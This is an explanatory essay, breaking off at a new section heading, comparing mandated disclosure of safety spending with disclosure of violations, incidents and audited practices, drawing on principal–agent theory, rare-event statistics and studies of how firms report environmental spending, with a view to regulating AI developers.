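# Mandated disclosure of safety spending compared with disclosure of violations, incidents and audited practices

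## What firms can be made to report, and how reporting is meant to work

Mandated disclosure is regulation that compels firms to publish facts about themselves and leaves others to act on those facts. Securities law is the best-known American example. In 1913 Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who campaigned against the hidden fees of investment bankers, proposed that businesses be required to reveal basic financial information. Congress took up the idea after the crash of 1929, in laws passed in 1933 and 1934. Mary Graham, who tells this history in *The Power of Publicity* (2002), notes that Brandeis also wanted to use publicity to reduce social harms, but that this part of his programme went mostly unused until the 1980s. Disclosure rules of this kind then spread quickly to toxic chemicals, drinking water, food and much else. *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, a survey of US federal rules, counts 133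 new disclosure rules between 1996 and 2005.

A legislator who wants to know how safely a firm operates can require it to report what it spends on safety, which rules it broke, what incidents occurred, or what an outside auditor found. These reports differ in how much a reader can learn from them and in how easily the firm can use them to look safer than it is. Lawmakers now face the same choice for developers of advanced AI systems, and most of the experience that could guide them comes from factories, hospitals, utilities and other older industries.

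### From resources to results

Imagine a factory that releases a toxic chemical through its chimney. It buys a filter. Its staff clean the filter and replace the worn parts. An inspector visits, and the factory passes or fails. Over the year the chimney emits more of the chemical or less. At each of these points a government could demand a disclosure item, meaning one specific figure, record or statement that a rule requires a firm to report:

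- The price of the filter, and the wages of the people who look after it, are a spending input: money, staff or computing resources devoted to a purpose, reported as an amount or a share.
- The maintenance routine becomes an audited practice once an outside party has checked it against stated criteria.
- The inspector's finding is a conduct measure, a record of what the firm did or failed to do.
- The pounds of chemical that left the chimney are an outcome measure, a count or quantity of results. Injuries and incidents belong here too.

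Medicine has used a similar chain for decades. In 1966, the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed judging care by its structure, process and outcome. According to *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong*, a paper on quality in epidemiology, he defined structure as the conditions of care, such as facilities and staff, process as the activities of care, and outcomes as the changes in people attributable to it. *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?*, a systematic review, summarizes his view that good structures should promote good processes, which should then lead to better outcomes.

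Readers who know only the price of a factory's filter have to assume that the filter was installed, is maintained and is the right one for the chemical. They also have to assume that it is always in use, since a factory could pass an inspection and then run without the filter at night.

Results alone can be a poor measure of how safely a firm operates. Emissions may fall simply because orders fell. Injuries are partly a matter of chance, and a very small employer's injury rate can swing widely from year to year, which makes it hard for insurers to base premiums on it. Where the accidents to be prevented are rare and severe, a safe firm and a careless one may both report none for a long time. Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that rules about how firms manage their risks can work well where firms differ greatly and a regulator finds their outputs hard to monitor.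 The same reasoning supports disclosing audited practices as well as results.

### Who reads the figure, and what they do about it

The fullest account of how publication is supposed to lead to safer behaviour is Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007), which studies eighteen "targeted transparency" policies. Under these policies, a government requires organisations to publish standardised, comparable facts about specific products or practices to a broad audience for a particular public purpose. The category excludes warning labels, which give an instruction without the facts behind it, and right-to-know laws, which open files in general with no particular decision in view.

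Disclosure is meant to work in steps. A factory publishes its emissions, and a reader takes note and acts differently. The factory's managers notice the change, understand the reason for it, and decide that cutting emissions is better than putting up with the reaction. The process can fail at any step, and disclosure can miss its purpose even if every step works. Fung and colleagues give the example of nutrition labels on cookies. Shoppers might switch to cookies with less sugar and more saturated fat, or pick healthier cookies and eat many more of them. The label would then have changed shoppers' behavior without achieving its purpose.

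Several groups of readers could start the loop, and they have different kinds of leverage:

- Investors can sell their shares or charge more for capital. The first American reports of factories' toxic releases did push down the share prices of many listed companies, though only for a time.
- Customers can go elsewhere, provided that there is an elsewhere. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant.
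- Workers can leave, ask for higher pay or press for changes, but many of them have few other jobs to choose from.
- Local residents can protest or organise. They can also move away, but a polluting company hardly feels that and has little reason to respond to it.
- Regulators can use the figures to argue for stricter rules or to direct their enforcement.

Reporting can also influence the firm's own managers, even if no outsider reads the report. The toxic release rules forced many companies to add up their pollution for the first time, and some chief executives said that having to sign the reports made them look at the total for the first time. This effect depends on the figure being new to managers. Spending figures are probably less likely to have it, since managers have already approved the budget, though a total for "safety" may not exist until somebody asks for one.

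### When disclosure works

For Fung and colleagues, the most important condition is that new information becomes part of decisions people already make, which they call embedding. People have limited time and attention, so they rely on habits and rules of thumb and mostly don't use facts that take separate effort to find and decode. Whether they use a fact depends on whether it serves their own goals, whether it is available when and where they decide, and whether they can understand it. Restaurants in Los Angeles County must post the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window, and these grades do well on all three criteria. The data sheets that American employers must provide on hazardous chemicals do badly. Job seekers never see them, and in one study workers could understand only about 60 percent of the contents.

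The same conditions apply to the firm's response. Readers' reactions must affect something the firm cares about, reach its decision-makers, and make sense to them. A carmaker whose model sells badly after a poor rollover rating may need three or four years to redesign it. A food company may attribute a drop in sales to a rival's advertising when shoppers were in fact responding to the label.

To test the idea, Fung and colleagues reviewed the research on eight American policies. They rated three as highly effective (corporate financial reporting, the Los Angeles restaurant grades and the disclosure of mortgage lending), three as moderately effective (nutrition labels, toxic releases and workplace chemicals) and two as ineffective (reports on cardiac surgery in New York and Pennsylvania, and advance notice of plant closures). Policies with strongly embedded information generally rated higher.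 Notice of a plant closure, by contrast, comes sixty days ahead, long after the employer has decided.

This evidence is useful but weaker than it looks, because the same people scored both the embedding and the effectiveness, on eight cases. They rated the surgery reports as ineffective while listing four studies that found them effective. They also describe nutrition labels as only moderately embedded in one chapter and as a success at embedding in another, *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*. Toxic release reporting does not fit the theory neatly either, because the policy had some success even though home buyers, job seekers and most investors ignored the data. Regulators and members of Congress had wanted such figures for years and used them, and companies with reputations to protect acted in anticipation. A disclosure item may therefore work without a mass audience if a few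 readers with power over the firm can use the figure in work they already do.

None of the eight policies required firms to report what they spend on safety. The closest federal example in *An Unlikely Policy Innovation* is a 2003 rule that made labour unions report their receipts, their payments and how officers divided their time, but it concerned how unions are run, not physical safety. These cases therefore do not test the reasons that the general theory of disclosure gives for trusting or doubting spending figures.

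Besides embedding, *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age* sets out six features of a problem that suits disclosure. A gap in information must contribute to the harm, and publication must be able to close it. People must agree on how to measure improvement, and the measure must be simple enough to communicate. Readers must have the will and the means to choose better, and firms must be able to improve. Society must also be able to accept uneven results, because only some firms will respond.

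### A duty to report and a duty to reach a level

Leaded petrol failed that last test. Congress could have required labels on the pumps and let drivers choose. But lead can damage children's nervous systems, and legislators would not accept some communities breathing more of it than others, so they banned leaded petrol.

A ban is a duty to reach a level of zero. Governments can attach such duties to any point on the factory's chain. They can require the factory to install a particular filter. They can also set a target and leave the method to the factory, or require it to identify its hazards and plan for them, two options that *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) describes. A reporting duty requires the factory only to disclose the figure, not to reach a particular level. American water suppliers, for instance, must send their customers a yearly list of every contaminant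 they detect, including amounts well within the legal limits.

The difference matters because it changes what a firm gains by understating its emissions. Suppose the law limits the factory to 100 pounds of the chemical a year. At 104 pounds, the factory gains a lot from a slightly more generous way of estimating, since it turns a violation into compliance. At 60 pounds it gains nothing, and at 300 it gains little because it would still be over the limit. The incentive to understate is therefore strongest just above the limit. If the law requires the factory to report but sets no limit, a factory at 300 pounds has some reason to report 285, and one at 60 has some reason to report 57, but how much depends entirely on whether anyone reacts. If nobody does, the factory has little reason to understate its emissions or to cut them.

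Firms can therefore game disclosure too, because the pressure that would make them safer also rewards them for only looking safer. This can happen even where the law sets no threshold, if readers apply one of their own. Companies must report their earnings but have no duty to make a profit. Yet in research that Fung and colleagues describe, quarterly reports showed far more results of exactly zero than expected, and almost no small losses compared with small profits. Investors dislike a loss of any size, and companies had used their freedom in accounting to avoid showing one.

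Even a rule that only requires reporting has to be enforced, because weak pressure leads to neglect. For years the US Department of Labor reviewed only a small percentage of unions' financial reports and imposed modest penalties, and many reports came in late or incomplete.

### Four questions to put to any figure

The informativeness of a disclosure item is how much the reported figure should change a reader's beliefs about the firm's actual safety. If careful and careless factories would report about the same number, that number is not very informative, even if it is accurate. Gaming means improving the reported figure without improving what it is meant to measure.

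People and organizations can game reported figures without lying. Some companies achieved what researchers call "paper reductions" of toxic pollution by changing their definitions or switching between the various estimating techniques the rules allowed. Surgeons whose deaths are reported accurately can still improve their death rates by avoiding the sickest patients, and schools can raise their scores by drilling pupils for the test.

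Four questions bring out how far a given item is open to this, and how much it is worth in the first place.

In most disclosure policies, the firm produces the data about itself. Restaurant grades and car rollover ratings are exceptions, since inspectors assign the grades and a federal agency produces the ratings.

Mandated reports can omit information for political reasons or because of the unit of measurement. For political reasons, early toxic release reports left out power plants, mines, and firms that handled less than a set quantity of a chemical. The reports also measured releases in pounds, with no adjustment for how poisonous a chemical was or how many people it reached, and journalists then named the "worst" polluters by weight.

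Whether a firm is likely to distort a reported figure depends partly on how hard distortion is compared with real improvement. If a new estimating method takes a day's work and a new filter costs a year's profit, some firms will probably change how they estimate rather than install the filter.

A large fine for misreporting does little if nobody can detect the errors. The toxic release rules carried penalties of 25,000 dollars for each reporting violation, but nobody systematically audited the data.

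For the factory with the filter, the answers might look like this:

| Item | Who produces it | What it omits | How the factory could bend it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent on pollution control | The factory's accountants | Whether anyone installed the filter, and whether it works | Move ordinary repair costs into the category | An accountant can confirm the payments, but will find it harder to judge the category |
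| Audited maintenance routine | The factory's staff keep the log, and an auditor reports on it | Everything outside the audit's criteria | Negotiate narrow criteria, or tidy the log before the audit | A second auditor or a regulator with access to the site |
| Violations | A government inspector | Breaches that the inspector did not see | Behave well during visits, or contest the findings | The inspector's agency, and anyone who can read its files |
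| Pounds emitted | The factory, by meter or by estimate | Toxicity, exposure and chemicals that are not on the list | Change the estimating method | Anyone with an independent monitor near the chimney |

Moving repair costs into the pollution budget is an example of reclassification, in which a firm puts an existing cost into a favoured category and changes nothing else about the factory. Every invoice behind the new total can be genuine, so an accountant who checks only the payments will find nothing wrong.

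## How much a reported figure can reveal

People outside a factory cannot watch its staff clean a filter. They see only figures that the cleaning may affect, such as the maintenance bill or the pounds of chemical emitted, and must decide how much weight to give each one. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. A principal wants a job done well, an agent does it out of sight, and the principal can reward only what both can observe. The principal is an employer or an insurer in the standard examples, but in safety disclosure it is the public, or a regulator acting for the public, and the agent is the firm. No contract sets the firm's pay, but investors, customers and regulators create a similar incentive when they treat firms with better figures more favorably.

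### When a further figure is worth having

The basic result comes from Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*. An agent chooses an amount of effort, a. Effort and luck together produce a result, x, which both sides can see. A flat wage would give the agent no reason to work. Pay that followed the result closely would make the agent bear the luck as well, and agents who dislike risk want compensation for that. The best contract is a compromise, and it satisfies

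G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a)

Here s(x) is the agent's pay when the result is x, and the principal keeps the rest, x − s(x). G′ and U′ are the values the principal and the agent place on one more dollar. The term f(x, a) is the probability of result x at effort a, and fₐ(x, a) is how much that probability changes when effort rises slightly. The number λ depends on the least the agent will accept. The number μ is positive because, under the best available contract, the principal would still like the agent to put in more effort.

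The last fraction is positive for results that become more likely when the agent works harder, and negative for results that become less likely. Pay should therefore depend on what a result indicates about effort, which can differ from how good the result is. If a natural disaster destroys a crop, the loss is no evidence of how hard the farm workers worked, so they should not lose pay for it beyond ordinary risk sharing.

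Now suppose that both sides can see a second signal, y. Holmstrom proved that a contract using y can make both of them better off unless the probabilities split into two parts:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

The left side is the joint probability of x and y at effort a. On the right, the factor g does not contain a, so anyone who already knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. If a factory reports that it emitted 104 pounds of a chemical, also stating that it exceeded 100 pounds adds no information. The exact figure is useful, however, if the factory has reported only that it exceeded 100. The same test applies when a principal already has several signals and is considering another. The new signal has to add information about effort beyond what all the others provide together.

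Under this rule, known as the informativeness principle, even a very noisy signal is worth using if it is free to collect. A signal can also be worth using when the agent's effort doesn't affect it. The factory's production volume may have nothing to do with how carefully it runs its filter, but readers who know the volume can tell whether low pollution comes from careful filtering or low production. This is the reason to publish a denominator, the amount of activity against which events are counted, such as hours worked or test runs. Real contracts often leave out such information. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of chief executives' bonuses, which companies often fail to adjust for how other firms in the same industry did.

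Safety spending easily passes the test in most cases. Emissions depend partly on luck, so if two factories have the same emissions, the one that spent more on its filter is somewhat more likely to have been careful. But the principle does not establish how valuable a signal is. Holmstrom's rough guide is that a signal is more valuable if it changes the fraction fₐ/f more, though he doubted that anyone could make this precise in general. He also warned that an informative signal may bring no improvement if the parties can use only simple contracts. This warning matters for disclosure because readers of disclosures mostly use rules of thumb.

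The same paper describes two arrangements, useful for designing disclosure, that save money on collecting the extra signal while keeping some of the incentive. A principal can pay for the signal only when the result is bad enough, as a regulator does when it investigates after an accident. Or the principal can decide at random whether to collect it, which works well if the signal is very precise.

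### Activities that nobody counts

Holmstrom's agent chooses only how hard to work. A factory manager also chooses what to work on, and can put more effort into whatever the report counts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, built a model of this choice. In its simplest version the agent divides effort between two tasks, and the principal can measure only one of them. The best strength of reward for the measured task, α, is

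α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r · σ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more hour on the measured task and on the unmeasured one. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much an hour on one task adds to the burden of an hour on the other. The agent therefore spends C₁₂/C₂₂ fewer hours on the unmeasured task for every extra hour on the measured one. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure.

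Suppose the factory has to report how many times its staff cleaned the filter, but not how often they checked the pipes for leaks. An extra hour of cleaning is worth 2, an hour of checking is worth 4, and each extra hour of cleaning takes half an hour away from checking. A reward for cleaning then gains 2 and loses 4 × ½ = 2. The top of the formula is zero, so the best reward for cleaning is none, even if the count is perfectly accurate. This is the model's explanation for why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output. This explanation depends on people doing some of the uncounted work anyway, out of habit or pride, and on the possibility that a reward for something else can draw them away from it. One remedy is to divide the jobs so that the person who does the uncounted work gains nothing from the counted work.

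So the informativeness principle alone is not enough to decide what firms should report. Before a reporting rule exists, high spending may be a fair sign of a careful firm. Once readers reward high spending, careless firms also have a reason to spend more, on whatever raises the total most easily.

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two properties. Risk is how far luck moves the figure. Distortion is how far the activities that improve the figure differ from the activities that improve the thing it stands for. List what one unit of each activity adds to safety, and call the list s. List what the same unit adds to the reported figure, and call that f. Treat both lists as arrows. If they point the same way, a firm that tries to raise the figure also does the most useful things for safety. The cosine of the angle θ between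 them measures how close they are:

cos θ = (s · f) / (|s| × |f|)

The dot product s · f is the sum of the products of matching entries. The length |s| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in s, and |f| is the same for f. A cosine of 1 means there is no distortion, and a cosine of 0 means that raising the figure has no net effect on safety.

Suppose a factory has two activities. A unit of filter maintenance adds 3 to safety and a unit of staff training adds 1, so s = (3, 1). A unit of each costs the same, so a spending figure counts them equally and f = (1, 1). Then s · f = 4, the lengths of s and f are √10 and √2, and the cosine is 4/√20, or about 0.89. If the factory adds an activity that counts as safety spending but adds no safety, such as a consultant's report that nobody reads, the lists become (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the cosine falls to 4/√30, or about 0.73.

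How much safety this loses depends on costs. Suppose luck plays no part and doing an amount e of any activity costs e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The ideal factory does 3 units of maintenance and 1 of training, for a benefit of 10, a cost of 5 and a net gain of 5. If readers reward only total spending, the best they can get is 2 units of each, for a benefit of 8, a cost of 4 and a net gain of 4. That is 80 percent of the ideal, the square of the cosine, 0.89. With the useless third activity, the best possible result falls to 53 percent. If that activity costs only a quarter as much as the other two, the cosine drops to 0.52 and the result to 27 percent. Reclassification may cost even less than that.

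A figure for actual harm would have a cosine of 1 in this example because the useless activity would not improve it, but its weakness is risk.

### Counting rare events

Incident counts are the most obvious outcome measure, and luck affects them most when incidents are few. Suppose that incidents happen independently of one another, at a steady average of λ a year. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in Holmstrom's formula.) The probability of exactly k incidents in a year then follows the Poisson distribution,

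P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. Compare a factory that averages one incident a year with another that averages two:

| Incidents in the year | Safer factory (λ = 1) | Less safe factory (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 32% |

The safer factory has half the other's risk, yet it records more incidents in about 18 percent of years and the same number in about 21 percent. A reader who ranks the two on one year's figures will therefore fail to put the safer one ahead about 39 percent of the time. Ten years of records cut this to roughly 4 percent, provided that neither factory changes in the meantime, but few readers can wait that long to choose a supplier or an employer.

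The rarer an incident is, the less a yearly count reveals about which factory is safer. If one factory averages one incident in a hundred years and another averages two, both will report zero in 97 percent of years.

A clean record still gives some information about a firm's incident rate. If a firm averages λ incidents a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). That chance is 5 percent when λT is about 3, so T years without an incident put a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/T a year on the firm's rate. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one incident would have been more than 95 percent. Three clean years are therefore compatible with an average of one incident a year. A single factory would need 300 clean years to lower the bound to one incident in a hundred years.

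The arithmetic is the same if T counts something other than years. No failures in 3,000 test runs gives a bound of about one failure per 1,000 runs, and pooling 300 similar factories for one year gives as much evidence as watching one for 300 years. But the pooled figure describes the group and can't show which of the 300 is careless. Including minor events gives bigger numbers, though readers then have to assume that a firm with few minor events will also have few disasters.

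### Incidents that go unnoticed

In the examples so far, the factories have recorded every incident, but in practice some may go unnoticed or unrecorded. The detection rate, d, is the share of incidents that the firm or an inspector notices and records, so the average number in the report is λ × d.

Suppose the safer factory averages one incident a year and, because it has good monitors, records 90 percent of its incidents. The less safe factory averages two a year and records 30 percent. They will report 0.9 and 0.6 incidents a year on average, so the less safe factory will look safer. This happens whenever the less safe factory's detection rate is lower by a larger factor than its incident rate is higher. Here, its detection rate is a third of the other factory's and its incident rate is twice as high.

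Waiting longer reduces the effect of luck but makes this problem worse. The expected totals are 9 and 6 over ten years and 90 and 60 over a hundred, so a reader who waits becomes more confident in the wrong ranking. Incomplete detection also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If a firm detects only a share d of its incidents, the upper bound on its annual incident rate after T years with none reported is 3/(d × T). At 30 percent detection, that is about 10/T, more than three times the bound with full detection.

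Firms also choose how hard to look for incidents, and looking is part of running a safe factory, so a measure that seemed free of distortion can be distorted after all. Suppose the earlier example includes a third activity, searching for leaks, which adds 1 to safety because staff can repair what they find. The safety list is now (3, 1, 1). If readers reward low incident counts, maintenance and training still improve the figure, but searching makes it worse, so the figure's list might be (3, 1, −1). The cosine between the two lists is 9/11, or 0.82, compared with 0.87 for a spending figure that counts all three activities equally. With these invented numbers, spending is the less distorted measure. In practice, reports often do rise when firms or inspectors look harder.

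The informativeness principle suggests reporting monitoring effort alongside a factory's count of leaks as a partial remedy. Readers can interpret the count better if they know how much effort goes into finding leaks, such as the number of working monitors or the hours that staff spend searching. An input figure can therefore be worth requiring even if it would be a poor guide to safety on its own.

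### Watching inputs or watching results

Economists have also compared inputs and outputs directly, though their inputs are rarely budgets. *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, an experiment with maternity care providers in India, treated adherence to recommended medical treatment as the input and health outcomes as the output. Adherence is a measure of conduct, and findings about such inputs apply to spending only to the extent that money reliably buys the right conduct.

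The simplest trade-off is between risk and the cost of monitoring. Lazear and Rosen (1981) explain that paying workers for their input generally exposes them to less luck than paying for output, but invites shirking if the employer cannot easily check the input. When checking is expensive enough, paying for output can be better despite the extra risk. In safety reporting, an outsider can check a payment quite cheaply, but checking what the payment achieved is expensive.

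An agent often knows better than the principal how hard the job is, and can gain by exaggerating the difficulty. Maskin and Riley (1984) analysed this problem in *Input versus output incentive schemes*. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, apply that paper's general answer to a manager who can save effort by investing in equipment and hiring staff. Under plausible assumptions, a contract based on the saving achieved (an output) is better than one based on the investment (an input).

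*Input Versus Output Monitoring* (Khalil and Lawarree, 1995) found that whether a principal should monitor input or output depends mainly on who keeps the residual, which is what is left after the agreed payments. The principal should monitor output if the agent keeps the residual, but monitoring input is more efficient if the principal keeps it. This is compatible with Dewatripont and Maskin's result, because the manager in their model keeps the residual.

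Suppose the factory can cut its emissions easily but tells the regulator that this would be hard. If the regulator believes it, sets a lenient emissions target and checks only emissions, the factory meets the target with little work and keeps the savings. If the regulator instead requires and checks the hours of filter maintenance that a factory in real difficulty would need, the false claim saves the factory nothing, because an hour of maintenance costs it as much as it would cost any other factory. The neighbours benefit from the extra reduction in emissions. But if the factory could recover the chemical and sell it, it would keep the benefit of its hidden advantage, and the regulator would do better to measure emissions. Most of the benefit of preventing harm to outsiders goes to the outsiders, so this argument favours checking inputs, as long as someone can verify the maintenance itself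 and not just the bill.

Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that a principal gains nothing from monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk, because the contract can make the agent bear the consequences. A firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused, and could afford to, would need less outside scrutiny. But firms cannot pay for harm that exceeds what they own, so monitoring matters more as the possible harm grows.

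Dewatripont and Maskin found that a principal who can monitor only one of two inputs should choose the cheaper one when the agent's circumstances are uncertain enough. The agent will use little of the expensive input anyway, so monitoring it changes less. Their model concerns a manager's budget, and the rule can reverse when there is less uncertainty, but it is a reason not to assume that the largest item in a safety budget is the best one to report.

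All of this assumes that the principal knows which inputs help. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* considers a company with managers in Canada and Armenia. Headquarters understands the Canadian business, so it makes most of the decisions there. It can't judge which Armenian projects are profitable, so it leaves the choice to the local manager and pays for results. Similarly, a regulator that knows a certain filter works if staff maintain it can ask about the filter and its maintenance. A regulator that doesn't know which precautions work has more reason to ask for results, because a required input may be the wrong one and rewarding it would discourage the firm from finding something better.

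Input figures therefore suit cases where outsiders know what makes a firm safer, can verify that it happened, and would have to wait too long for results. They work better still when most of the benefit goes to the public and firms can count little useless activity towards the total. Outcome figures suit frequent events that every firm detects about equally well, especially where firms know more than regulators about how to prevent them. Some hazards suit neither kind of figure. AI catastrophes, for example, are too rare to count, and outsiders may not know which precautions work. Spending is then a weak substitute for outcome figures, because nobody can be sure what the money should buy. Records of what the firm did, and outside checks on whether its precautions work, are at least more closely related to preventing harm than spending figures are.

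## How spending figures are produced and how they are bent

A company's accounts record every payment it makes, but few companies keep an account for "safety". To publish a total, someone has to go through salaries, repairs, contractors' fees and equipment purchases and decide how much of each counts as safety spending, if any. The total therefore depends on those decisions as well as on what the company spent.

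### From invoices to a published total

Laine, Järvinen and colleagues (2017), in *Ambiguity of financial environmental information*, studied how a Finnish energy company produced its environmental spending figures. They interviewed 26 employees, from the chief executive down to the staff of its peat business. The company is one of the world's largest peat producers and had published such figures since 1988. Some of its reports broke the spending down by site, apparently to the nearest thousand euros.

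Contractors did all of the company's production, which made its environmental spending hard to calculate. Suppose a contractor spends a month at a site, partly extracting peat and partly maintaining the ponds that clean the water running off it, and sends one invoice for 20,000 euros. This is a joint cost, because one payment serves two purposes. The company reports 5,000 euros of environmental spending if its accountant decides that a quarter of the work was environmental, and 10,000 if the accountant decides that half was. The company's accountants made these splits by hand, and a financial manager told the researchers that the result depended on personal discretion. People at the sites knew what the work was for, but the accountants did not always get that information.

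The company had written guidance on calculating environmental spending from the Finnish Accounting Board, the national statistics office and its own policy. But the staff who entered the invoices had other things to do, and the chief of accounting remarked that a worker who had to consider ten things for each invoice would never finish one. When the finance staff queried the accounting system, they found that people had not coded invoices correctly. A project manager described a somewhat panicked search for missing information every year. The figures were rough because nobody inside the company needed them to be exact, and nobody in this account was trying to deceive anyone.

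The total depended as much on what counted as environmental spending as on the arithmetic. Finnish peat producers need environmental permits, and most of the company's environmental spending went on meeting the terms of its permits or of stricter ones it expected. One business controller thought that only spending beyond the legal minimum should count. The company counted all of it, and so could present the cost of obeying the law as a sign of commitment. Under the controller's definition, the total would have been much lower even though the work at the sites was the same.

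Total spending can also rise because further gains are smaller and cost more. The chief executive said that the company purified water efficiently on 80 percent of its land, and that the remaining 20 percent would cost 50 million euros. The chief financial officer worried that reporting costs could encourage the wrong kind of thinking, and wanted to know the effect on the environment. Laine and colleagues add that the prominence of the spending figures displaced efforts to measure performance in other ways. They studied one company at one time, so they can't show how common these problems are, but few researchers have been able to follow such a figure inside a company.

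A company can also choose when to count its spending. It can report a filter that costs 100,000 dollars and lasts ten years as 100,000 dollars in the year of purchase or as 10,000 dollars a year for ten years. Under the first method, spending drops to zero in the second year, though the filter works as well as before. A company that wants a higher figure this year can place its January order in December. It can also publicise planned spending without being obliged to spend the money.

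A company can also inflate its reported spending by paying higher prices to a related company, meaning one under the same ownership. Suppose the owner of a factory also owns the firm that maintains its filter. If the maintenance firm raises its fee from 10,000 to 15,000 dollars, the factory can report 50 percent more spending on maintenance, even though the filter gets the same care and the extra 5,000 dollars goes to a firm with the same owner.

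Many spending figures are ratios, so the company or the regulator must also choose a denominator. A company that spends 2 million dollars on safety and has sales of 100 million spends 2 percent of sales. If its sales fall to 80 million, the share rises to 2.5 percent. The same 2 million would be 10 percent of a capital budget of 20 million. The Finnish company's first published figure also used investment as the denominator. It reported that 7 percent of its investment in production fields had gone to environmental protection. An AI developer could divide by its payroll, its computing budget or its research budget.

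### What speaks for a spending figure

Still, spending figures have advantages that other disclosures lack. A payment leaves a trace outside the company, because the supplier records the same sum as income. In China, the tax authority keeps the invoices between firms and their business partners. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that these records make it hard for a firm to invent research spending out of nothing. Large companies already have their accounts audited every year, so a regulator can build on that work, though an audit is better evidence of total spending than of how the spending is categorized.

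The figure also exists for every year and every company, including companies that have never had an accident. If a factory halves its maintenance budget, readers have a warning before anything goes wrong. Spending also means giving up money that the company could have used for something else. Even Laine and colleagues, who doubt the value of the Finnish company's figures, accept that spending more on the environment will probably reduce a company's environmental impact somewhat.

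### Environmental investment by American companies

American securities law requires companies to report a spending figure but does not set a level they must reach. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long required listed companies to estimate their capital spending on environmental control facilities. Before 2020, the estimate had to cover the rest of the current year, the following year and any further period the company thought material, according to Sidley's *Environmental Update* (2019). The SEC rewrote the rule in 2020 but kept the estimate, and the accounting firm PwC lists it among the material effects of complying with government regulation. Companies need to report the spending only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important, as GAO's *Environmental Disclosure* (2004) explains.

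In *Corporate disclosure of environmental capital expenditures*, Cho, Freedman and Patten (2012) studied Fortune 500 companies in industries that had to report both their toxic releases and the chemical hazards their workers faced. In the overwhelming majority of cases, the environmental capital spending that companies disclosed was too small to be material. The law therefore probably did not require them to publish it, and most of the disclosures appear to have been voluntary.

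The companies that chose to disclose did not later improve their environmental performance relative to those that disclosed nothing. Among companies of similar size in similar industries, those that disclosed had the worse record. Cho and colleagues conclude that companies used the figures to manage political and regulatory pressure. They measured pollution with the toxic release reports, which companies compile themselves. They also caution that smaller companies or other industries might behave differently.

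Silva-Gao (2012), in *The Disclosure of Environmental Capital Expenditures*, found the opposite among American electric utilities. Those with lower emission rates for three greenhouse gases were more likely to report an amount. They also invested more overall and had better financial results. Silva-Gao argues that good performers disclose their spending to distinguish themselves from competitors.

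The two studies may both be right, since they counted different things as pollution and sampled different industries. A utility's greenhouse gas rate depends heavily on the fuel it burns, and equipment that removes sulphur or mercury from its smoke does little to change that rate. A company could therefore rank well on greenhouse gases and badly on toxic releases. The Fortune 500 sample also mixed industries that the public distrusts to very different degrees, and a company with a bad reputation has more reason to publicize its spending. Electric utilities are more alike and follow much the same rules.

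A companion study, Silva Gao's *Do investors value environmental capital spending?*, covers utilities from 2005 to 2007. The federal Environmental Protection Agency issued new rules on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury in 2005, and companies expected limits on greenhouse gases to follow. Environmental investment was associated with a higher market value at utilities with low carbon emissions and a lower market value at those with high emissions. Silva Gao reasons that the cleaner utilities were investing voluntarily, ahead of future rules, while the dirtier ones were paying to catch up with existing rules. Silva Gao infers these motives from emission rates and does not observe them directly. If the inference is right, investors valued the same amount of spending differently depending on why they thought the company was spending it.

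A low figure is just as ambiguous, because it may come from a clean company with little left to fix or from a polluting one that has postponed the work. Ashcroft and Smith (2008), in *Impact of environmental regulation on financial reporting of pollution activity*, examined whether the environmental costs that American and Canadian firms reported reflected their pollution. Their findings suggest that many firms had failed either to record or to fund necessary spending.

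Most of this evidence concerns companies that chose to report their spending, a choice that can itself reflect well or badly on a company. If every company had to publish the amount, however small, readers would have only the amount to go on, so these studies are a poor guide to how informative a compulsory figure would be. They do show that readers need to know a company's industry, pollution and legal duties to make much sense of its spending, and that readers who know its pollution have less need of the spending figure.

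Projections are even less reliable. An earlier paper by Patten, who co-wrote the Fortune 500 study, *The accuracy of financial report projections of future environmental capital expenditures* (2005), found that companies tended to spend less on environmental investment than they had projected. A company benefits immediately from overstating its plans, and few readers check a year later. Bad planning may also explain part of the gap, since *Does managerial ability affect the quality of environmental financial disclosure?* (2019) found smaller projection errors at companies with more able managers. A regulator can address either cause by requiring companies to report the actual amount next to the earlier projection, as California does with its utilities' safety budgets.

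### Relabelling at a threshold

So far, the size of the figure has affected only the company's image. A threshold attaches other consequences to it, and the best measurements of the effect come from studies of Chinese tax law.

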